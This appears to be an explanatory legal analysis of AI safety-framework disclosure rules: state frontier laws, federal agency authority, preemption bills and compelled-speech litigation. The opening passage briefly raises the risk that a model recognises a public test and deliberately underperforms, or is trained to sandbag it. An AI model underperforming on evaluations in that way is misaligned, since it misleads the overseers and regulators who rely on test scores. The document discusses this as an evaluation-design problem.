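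The number of attempts also matters. Suppose the model takes over the network 40 percent of the time, well above the 30 percent that the developer's threshold implies. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 17 percent chance that the model succeeds fewer than 3 times in 10 and the developer places a dangerous model below the threshold. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, the chance of that error falls below 2 percent. If the developer instead runs the set of ten twice and reports only the lower result, the chance rises from 17 percent to about 31 percent, so a rule should require developers to report every run.

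A fixed test's main attraction is that it removes most of these choices. A buyer or regulator could compare five developers' scores directly. But a public test can leak into training data, so a model may do well because it has seen the answers. A model might also recognize the test and deliberately underperform, or a developer might train it to do badly on those 100 exercises while it can still hack well on other tasks. Companies also have more reason to optimize for a single score when more depends on it.

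Tests also become outdated, as OpenAI's older ones did, but a test isn't necessarily obsolete just because many models have crossed its danger threshold. If completing 60 exercises meant that a model could cause a catastrophe, the threshold would still be correct after every leading model had crossed it. But the connection between the score and the harm would go out of date as defenders improved, since an attack that would have worked in 2026 may fail in 2028. The threshold would also stop being useful for planning, because a developer whose models had all crossed it couldn't use it to decide when to add stronger safeguards. The EU code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, which deals with the planning problem without naming a test.

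DIGIT might also lack the legal power to set a pass mark. Both state laws refer to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests the legislatures meant for developers to choose them. A rule that defined "in detail" as a list of facts would fit that wording much better than one that replaced the developer's threshold with the state's.

The list of required facts is the best of these options for a rule that takes months to amend. Its weakness is that it makes developers hard to compare. DIGIT could reduce this problem by also asking them to report their scores on one shared test. The scores would have no legal consequences, so companies would have less reason to game the test. DIGIT could also name the test in guidance and replace it when it stopped being useful, without repeating the rulemaking procedure.

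### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Large developers have to follow the frameworks they publish. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties give published commitments some force, but they could also discourage developers from making clear ones.

Suppose one company promises to cut off access to a dangerous model within 24 hours and takes 30, while a rival promises to act "in a timely manner" and takes two weeks. The first company has broken its framework even though it acted much faster, while the second can argue that it kept its word. A cautious lawyer who saw this would remove the 24-hour deadline from the next version.

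The law's treatment of honest mistakes makes this worse. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This excuse applies only to the ban on such statements. New York's act has no defense for a developer that tried to meet its own 24-hour deadline and failed for a good reason, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

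The incentive is real but may be fairly weak. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company large enough to have the duty. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or about the violation being used as evidence in a private lawsuit. Developers also wrote vague frameworks before any law imposed penalties. Google DeepMind's, for example, referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Some of the vagueness has other causes, including uncertainty about what future models will need.

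Requiring minimum content is the most direct remedy. In New York, a large developer faces the same penalties for failing to publish a compliant document as for breaking its own framework. If "in detail" has a definite meaning, the rival with the "timely" promise is also at risk, because its framework was too vague to comply. The lawyer then has to weigh the risk of being too vague against the risk of breaking a specific promise. This works only if officials are willing to say that a framework lacks detail, and a DIGIT rule listing the required facts would give them a much firmer basis for saying so. No agency in California can write such a rule, so a court would have to decide whether a vague sentence describes how a developer "approaches" a topic, which is an easy standard to meet.

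A developer that finds its 24-hour deadline unrealistic can change it to 72 hours, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This makes a precise promise less frightening to make. However, the duty to justify changes falls more heavily on precise frameworks than on vague ones. Changing 24 hours to 72 is plainly a material modification, and journalists will notice it. A company that promised to act "in a timely manner" can slow down without changing its framework, so it doesn't have to give a reason.

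Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its voluntary safety policy illustrates the limits of requiring developers to give reasons for changes. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if its competitors carried on. A commitment to stop is among the easiest for outsiders to check, since they can see whether a company releases a model. The state laws didn't cover this change because they apply only to the framework a developer publishes to comply with them, which Anthropic keeps as a separate document. But if the pause commitments had been in that framework, California's law would still have let the company remove them and be bound by the weaker text, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The state would have had no power to reject those reasons as inadequate.

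The revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is poor evidence that the law caused it, especially because the company's stated reason concerned competitors, not legal liability.

A more practical problem is that the 30-day period leaves unclear which threshold applies before a change is published. Suppose a developer's new model succeeds 4 times in the test above, which crosses the threshold of 3. On March 1 the company raises the threshold to 5, on March 5 it releases the model, and on March 31 it publishes the new framework with a justification. Officials could argue that the release was a violation because the published version still applied on March 5. The company could reply that the law expressly gave it 30 days. Neither statute settles this. DIGIT could settle it with a short rule that a weaker threshold takes effect only after the developer has published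 it.

A defense for missed commitments would also help. The state could waive or reduce the penalty if a developer missed a precise target, told DIGIT promptly and explained why. The company that took 30 hours would then be no worse off than its slower rival, and its lawyer would have less reason to delete the number. The legislature, rather than DIGIT, would probably have to add this defense, because the statute sets the penalties and the attorney general decides whether to seek them.

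## US federal agencies acting without an AI disclosure statute

The RAISE Act, though vague in places, gives DIGIT a definition of which companies are covered and a list of what a safety framework must address. Congress has not passed a general disclosure statute for AI models, so a federal agency that wants information from developers, or wants to stop the states from demanding it, has to find the power in an older law. ONC was able to do this for health software because it already ran a certification program. Three other agencies have made less progress. The Commerce Department relied on a 1950 defense production law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) looked to telecommunications law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) turned to the general ban on deceptive business practices that it enforces.

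### How far an old statute stretches

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A federal agency had required herring fishing companies to pay for the observers on their boats, although the statute didn't say who should pay in that fishery. A lower court had accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. Judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they now reject a reasonable reading if they think another is better.

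Under the decision, Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term or fill in details. Judges must respect that choice and check only that the agency stayed within its power and explained itself. A law telling an agency to set the minimum contents of safety frameworks would therefore give it wide discretion over those contents. A law that lets an agency study the defense industry gives it much less discretion, because a judge would first have to decide whether an AI safety report belongs in such a study.

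The major questions doctrine adds a second limit. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, courts look for "clear congressional authorization". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court found no such authorization in a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency had read as letting it shift electricity generation away from coal. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims to have found the power in an old statute after Congress has declined to grant it. Displacing the AI laws of many states is much more likely to count as a major question than sending a questionnaire to a dozen AI companies, which may be too small to qualify.

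Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts also find implied preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. An agency can preempt state law only within the power Congress gave it. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because it only directs federal agencies.

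### Commerce and the Defense Production Act

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months.

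The rule also covered companies with computing clusters that were connected by fast networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. The bureau would thus have known which companies could train a model with that much computation, as well as which were doing so.

After each notification, the bureau would have given the company 30 days to answer questions about its training activities, its physical and computer security, who held the model weights, and the results of adversarial testing. The bureau expected the rule to reach no more than 15 companies. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential, so buyers and researchers would not have seen them. But officials could have asked follow-up questions, which a reader of a published system card cannot do.

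The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The bureau reasoned that the military may depend on these models and needs to know whether they are reliable and well protected. An opponent could have argued that permanent quarterly reporting on safety tests goes beyond an occasional industry survey and amounts to regulation. But the Act's language on collecting information is broad, and the rule would only have required companies to answer questions, so the bureau had a respectable case even after *Loper Bright*.

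No court had to decide the question, because the bureau never finalized the proposal, which carried out the Biden order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. ONC's model cards, by contrast, were already in a final rule, so ONC needed ten months of notice and comment to remove them.

### The FCC's inquiry and the separate disclosure standard

The FCC has faced two questions about state AI laws, and only the later one concerns model documentation. In September 2025, the commission opened an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the construction of wired networks. In one paragraph, it asked whether state laws limiting the use of AI were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services. It raised the same issue in a parallel proposal on wireless networks. On December 11, in Executive Order 14365, President Trump told the commission to consider a national standard for what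 developers must disclose about their models, which would displace the states' own rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, filed objections six days after the order, but in response to the September inquiry. That inquiry rested on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state rules that prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service. In their *Reply Comments* (2025), they argue that AI is an "information service", which generates or transforms information, whereas telecommunications carries a user's information unchanged. The commission lacks authority to regulate information services. The attorneys general cite *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that the commission cannot preempt state law in an area it has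 no authority to regulate.

They also raise the major questions doctrine, because Congress never clearly gave the commission authority over state AI laws. Congress had just considered and rejected preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Their last objection, a procedural one, is that the public couldn't tell what it was being asked to comment on, because the commission did not define AI or identify a single state law that kept anyone from offering a phone or data line.

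Some of the examples the attorneys general give are far-fetched. They warn that the commission could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer for filing a brief with invented citations, though the inquiry asked only about laws that effectively prohibit telecommunications. Their argument about information services is much stronger. In January 2025 another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the commission's net neutrality rules, holding that even internet access is an information service. A chatbot reached over the internet is even less like a telecommunications service.

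Industry groups defended the inquiry on narrow grounds. INCOMPAS, a trade association for network companies, wanted the commission to examine state laws that restrict AI in network management, fraud prevention or permit processing. The US Chamber of Commerce pointed to software that finds and repairs network faults. These are fair examples. If a state required a person to approve every decision by software that reroutes traffic around a broken cable, a carrier could plausibly argue that the law kept it from providing a service.

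None of this supports a disclosure standard for AI models. INCOMPAS defended the inquiry as "targeted" because it "does not regulate AI models writ large", but the standard in the executive order would. Section 253 lets the commission remove state barriers but not tell a developer what to publish, so using it against California's SB 53 would end the state's disclosure duty without creating a federal one.

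The day after the order, FCC Chair Brendan Carr announced that the commission would start a proceeding on the standard, as Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. The order gave the commission 90 days, starting when the Commerce Department identified the state laws it considered too burdensome. Commissioner Anna Gomez has called the commission's authority to preempt state AI laws "dubious at best", according to the law blog Regulatory Oversight. As far as public reporting shows, the commission has not proposed a disclosure standard since Carr's announcement or ruled on the AI question from its 2025 inquiry.

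### The FTC and undisclosed steering

The same executive order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency answered on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a company deceives customers if it misleads them, by a statement or an omission, about something that matters to their choices. The FTC proposes to apply this standard to companies that steer AI systems away from what users reasonably expect. Suppose a developer sells a tool that ranks job applicants by predicted performance. To reduce its legal risk in one state, the developer adjusts the rankings so that fewer older applicants end up at the bottom. Under the FTC's theory, an employer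 expects the most accurate prediction available, so the developer may be deceiving the employer by not disclosing the adjustment.

The developer can avoid the problem by disclosing what it does, but it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026). A sentence deep in a 200-page system card would probably not be enough. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception, but overstating how rarely a system makes them could, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC could therefore pursue a developer over a false accuracy figure in a model card without any AI statute, though it could not use the same theory to make every developer publish a model card.

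The preemption argument is less convincing. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law, saying it appears to "coerce" companies into altering their outputs, and described such a law as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. But if a developer can satisfy the FTC by telling customers about the alteration, it can comply with both state and federal law. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal ban on deception, which is difficult when the federal government lets companies make the same alteration openly.

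A policy statement also carries little weight against a state law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that such guidance creates no new legal obligations by itself. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a federal agency had asserted in the preamble to a drug-labeling rule that the rule preempted state lawsuits, and the Supreme Court gave that assertion no weight. Still, a cautious company that feared an FTC investigation might stop adjusting its outputs to comply with a state law, even if it expected to win in court.

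California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are largely outside this dispute because they require developers to publish documents and follow their own frameworks, and do not prescribe how a model should answer a question. Even Colorado's revised law mostly requires developers to give information to business customers. The FTC took comments until July 31.

### The White House Accord

The White House has also sought voluntary commitments, which need no statute. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by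 January 31, 2027.

An agency doesn't need power from Congress to accept a voluntary commitment, so *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine do not prevent this approach. The process is also fast, with the standards due four months after the signing. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so the first ones may begin work without knowing what minimum to apply. Outsiders have no right to comment on a draft, and companies that didn't sign have no duties. The commitments that Reuters describes also concern companies' internal controls, which give hospitals and researchers no information unless someone publishes the results.

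Two weeks before the signing, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition welcomed voluntary transparency as a step forward but objected that it would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The Accord's signatories could still face consequences for breaking a public promise, because the FTC can treat a false promise to customers as deception. But it would have to prove that the promise misled customers about something they cared about, which would be hard if the standard concerned, say, which executive signs off on a test.

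### Which agency the bills would empower

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would supply the missing authority. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, from March, would have the FTC set disclosure requirements together with the Commerce Department and two federal science and standards offices, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. A third House bill would require developers to report to the government. The Commerce Department would decide which models and events it covers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

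| Bill | Agency | What the bill fixes | What it leaves to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Who is covered, nine topics for safety frameworks and the items in a transparency report | Minimum contents of frameworks, which changes count as substantial, the licensing of outside verifiers, report formats and higher coverage thresholds |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | FTC | Broad subjects, including training data, safety tests and known risks | The exact disclosures, within a year |
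| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Reports within seven days of discovering dangerous activity | Which models are covered and which events developers must report |

H.R. 8094 covers models with more than 10 million monthly users, according to the bill tracker Legisletter (*H.R. 8094*, 2026). That threshold makes sense for consumer protection, but it could miss a powerful model that a developer uses only internally or sells to a few companies.

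Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, announced a disclosure bill on September 24. The FTC would enforce its requirements for certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. If the bill lets the FTC enforce the requirements but not write them, Congress would have to settle the details itself and amend the law when they went out of date. In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, the same senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI. Nutrition labels are easy to compare because a federal agency prescribes their format by rule.

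Other senators were negotiating a broader bill that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Officials might learn a great deal from that proof, but it would become public only if the law required it.

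### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take away

The FRONTIER Act contains the kind of delegation that *Loper Bright* protects. The Under Secretary "shall" issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks through notice and comment within 180 days of enactment, and must review them every year. New York's DIGIT may write such rules but doesn't have to. The Under Secretary would also have to define when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new transparency report, which California and New York leave to each developer.

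The bill also sets different thresholds from the states'. It would require frontier developers to publish a framework if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have to publish one, though it falls below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million a year. This closes a gap, since a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much from it.

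The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it. It also tells the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take gains in efficiency into account. Yet if more efficient training allowed dangerous models to be built with less computing than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The states would lose much of their own power in exchange for federal rules. The bill bars them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" makes it less certain than the sponsors suggest that the bill would override these laws. It could mean any duty beyond the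 federal ones, or only duties that a state adds after the bill passes, in which case the three existing laws would survive. A court would have to decide for itself which reading is better. Colorado's law would be largely unaffected under either reading because it concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk.

Supporters argue that developers need one national standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasts the bill's uniform requirements with a "fifty-state patch[work]" in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. The three frontier laws are so similar that complying with all of them is probably manageable today, but that could change if DIGIT adds its own duties or other states pass different laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, also objected,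 calling federal preemption a "non-starter" during the debate over an earlier draft of the bill, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

That June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The clause also has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause does displace the existing state laws, developers could spend most of that year with no enforceable duty to publish a framework.

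The longer-term risk is that the federal rules weaken after the state laws are gone. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements but could later reduce them to a few general sentences, much as ONC removed its model card. Developers would still have to address the statute's nine topics, but California and New York could no longer require more detail.

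## Compelled speech and trade secrets in court

The FRONTIER Act would settle whether a federal agency may write disclosure rules, but Congress cannot authorize a rule that violates the Constitution. The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its right to speak. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. Both limits also apply to the states, so a developer that accepts DIGIT's power to make rules could still ask a court to block a particular rule because of what the rule forces developers to publish.

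### Which test a court applies

The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under the resulting test, a government can compel a disclosure in commercial speech if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably relates to a substantial public interest. The requirement also can't be unjustified or so burdensome that it discourages companies from speaking. Country-of-origin labels on meat have passed this test.

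Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to other commercial speech, following *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electric utility. The government must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, a law that compels its content usually faces strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve it.

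The level of scrutiny depends largely on how a court classifies the document. Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. A safety framework on a company's website doesn't offer anything for sale, so a developer can argue for strict scrutiny.

### Where courts have drawn the line

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a disclosure that Congress had ordered. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to state, to the commission and on their websites, that the products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The divided court held that *Zauderer* covers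 only advertising and product labels. It added that the phrase would fail the *Zauderer* test anyway, because it made companies accept moral responsibility for a war. The court left in place the duty to investigate and report.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court reviewed a California law requiring disclosures from pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court found *Zauderer* inapplicable because the notice described the state's services rather than the center's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The notice probably failed even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have advertised its services itself. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. Although this was a fact about their own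 business, the Court found the requirement unjustified and too burdensome. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law much closer to the ones on AI. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states, accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but decided that the company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were not. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed. California agreed in a settlement the next year not to enforce these reporting requirements.

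The same court has since been more willing to uphold laws that require reports about products. PYMNTS reports that Oregon requires drug makers to report revenue and pricing data for certain expensive drugs and may publish much of it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025). According to *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, in the legal newsletter partoftheappeal, a company's information about its products can count as commercial speech even outside an advertisement.

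On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a clearer distinction in a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

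The court let California collect figures on emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". But the court held that emissions from suppliers and customers concern other people's conduct and are too remote from the company's own transactions for reporting them to be commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that this requirement probably failed.

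The climate-risk reports probably failed too, for a reason that matters more for AI. They require companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The court regarded these predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject. The panel was divided, and its ruling decides only which parts California can enforce while the case continues.

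### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

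On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), an extract from the order on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out his reasoning on speech. xAI argued that California was trying to influence the views its models express by targeting the data that goes into them. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He gave the example of a consumer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. He classified the summary as commercial speech.

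Bernal was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He rejected the suggestion that no consumer could use the summaries. He ruled for California at this stage mainly because xAI had not yet proved its case, but he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Evidence might still show that such broad summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demanded more than it needed.

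xAI's vagueness claim rests on the constitutional requirement that a law give fair notice of what it demands. The company objected that the act does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and held that an incomplete list is probably clear enough. His reasoning suggests that New York's phrase "in detail", which comes with ten topics, would also survive a vagueness claim.

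### Training data as property

xAI's trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general to show that it had any, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*. Ninth Circuit law requires a company to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Describing a secret in a public complaint would destroy it, but courts can accept such details under seal, so xAI or another developer could return with a stronger claim.

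The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned test data that Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that publishing trade secrets could be a taking if the company had submitted them while a statute promised confidentiality, but not if it knew when submitting them that the law allowed publication. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, well before the law passed, so a developer could argue that it chose its early training data expecting to keep the details secret. That argument is much weaker for a model it trains today.

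Supporters of AB 2013 compare the summary to an ingredient label. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, points out that xAI made the same comparison when arguing about trade secrets. But ingredient lists can be trade secrets too, and in 2002 another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, holding that the law took the tobacco companies' property. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires only a general summary, which need not reveal how much of each source a developer used.

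### The appeal and the Supreme Court

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argues that the summaries do not propose a transaction, that it has no economic motive to publish them, and that AB 2013 resembles the social media law in *X Corp.* Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings either. They distinguish *X Corp.* because AB 2013 makes developers describe a product, not take positions on disputed topics. California told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, also sided with the state. Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its argument that transparency laws can break up large companies'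 monopolies on information about their systems.

xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The climate decision, issued nine days before xAI's request, probably helps California on most of the twelve topics, because they concern what a developer itself did. xAI has a better argument about the two items that ask for purposes: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. Even there, a developer can usually answer without expressing a political view.

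PhRMA, the drug makers' association, has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Its petition (PhRMA, 2026) challenges both the use of intermediate scrutiny for government reporting requirements and the Ninth Circuit's treatment of trade secrets. PhRMA says the Ninth Circuit held that companies in a "highly regulated" market cannot reasonably expect to keep their secrets. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's views, which they do for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). A ruling for PhRMA would remove much of the support for Bernal's decision, though older Ninth Circuit cases also treat product disclosures as commercial speech.

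### No known suit against the frontier laws

As far as public reporting shows, nobody has sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or rules made under them. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the Justice Department moved in April 2026 to join xAI's suit against a different kind of AI law, Colorado's original AI act. The motion was apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December 2025 executive order.

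The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado replaced the act the next month. The argument would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate how developers treat different groups. A suit against those laws would more likely rest on compelled speech, trade secrets or preemption.

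### Three clauses an agency might write

Suppose DIGIT were considering three clauses for a rule. The table applies the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions to each clause, with hypothetical answers from a developer.

| | State the training compute | Publish evaluation results | Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's answer | 2.4 × 10^26 operations | With refusals switched off, the model took over the test network in 4 of 10 attempts | Few criminals could use this ability, and it helps defenders more |
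| Closest precedent | Emissions from a company's own operations | The same, if the developer reports its own tests | Climate-risk reports |
| Likely test | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Trade-secret risk | Moderate; rivals could estimate how efficiently the developer trains | Low for scores, higher for the test materials | Low, unless the reasons reveal safeguards |
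| Value to a reader | Low | High | High if candid, but hard to check |

The compute clause is the safest because it calls for one number about something the developer has already done. A developer could still object that the number does not help a customer choose a model, and Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest. DIGIT could better justify the clause by arguing that the figure lets outsiders check which models exceed the frontier laws' computing threshold. If a court worried about trade secrets, DIGIT could accept a range, as Europe's documentation form does for some recipients.

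Evaluation results are also facts, so a rule that requires developers to report the tests they ran, the conditions and the scores should hold up in court. A rule is riskier if the state dictates the conclusion drawn from those results. If a model that completed 60 of 100 hacking exercises had to carry the label "capable of catastrophic cyberattacks", its developer could compare the label to "conflict free". It could also cite a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about the danger.

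Developers might also argue that a requirement to publish every result punishes those that test most, since a company that runs no tests has nothing to report. An agency with the legal authority could respond by requiring the tests as well. A duty to run a test mainly regulates conduct, so it raises fewer free-speech problems than a duty to publish the results.

Under intermediate scrutiny, DIGIT would need evidence that the disclosures achieve something. According to WilmerHale, California had studies linking mandatory reports of companies' own emissions to cuts of about 7 to 8 percent. The state lost on its separate claim that the reports would prevent misleading advertising, because it had not shown that companies routinely misled anyone. A developer fighting a model-card rule could quote ONC's admission that it had no public evidence that anyone opened the health software cards. An agency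 that wants its rule to last should therefore record from the start who uses the documents.

The risk-explanation clause is the most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. Whether a risk is "acceptable" is a value judgment, and predicting the harm requires predicting what criminals and defenders will do. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. By the same logic, a state might find it easier to require a particular safeguard than to make a developer explain why it didn't use one.

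States can reasonably reply that the developer would write the explanation in its own words about its own product, and that product safety is a more ordinary subject for disclosure than climate policy. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. It rejected the free-speech claim, although it found other faults in the rule. But a company's reason for buying back shares is easier to call a fact than a developer's judgment about how much risk of mass death the public should bear.

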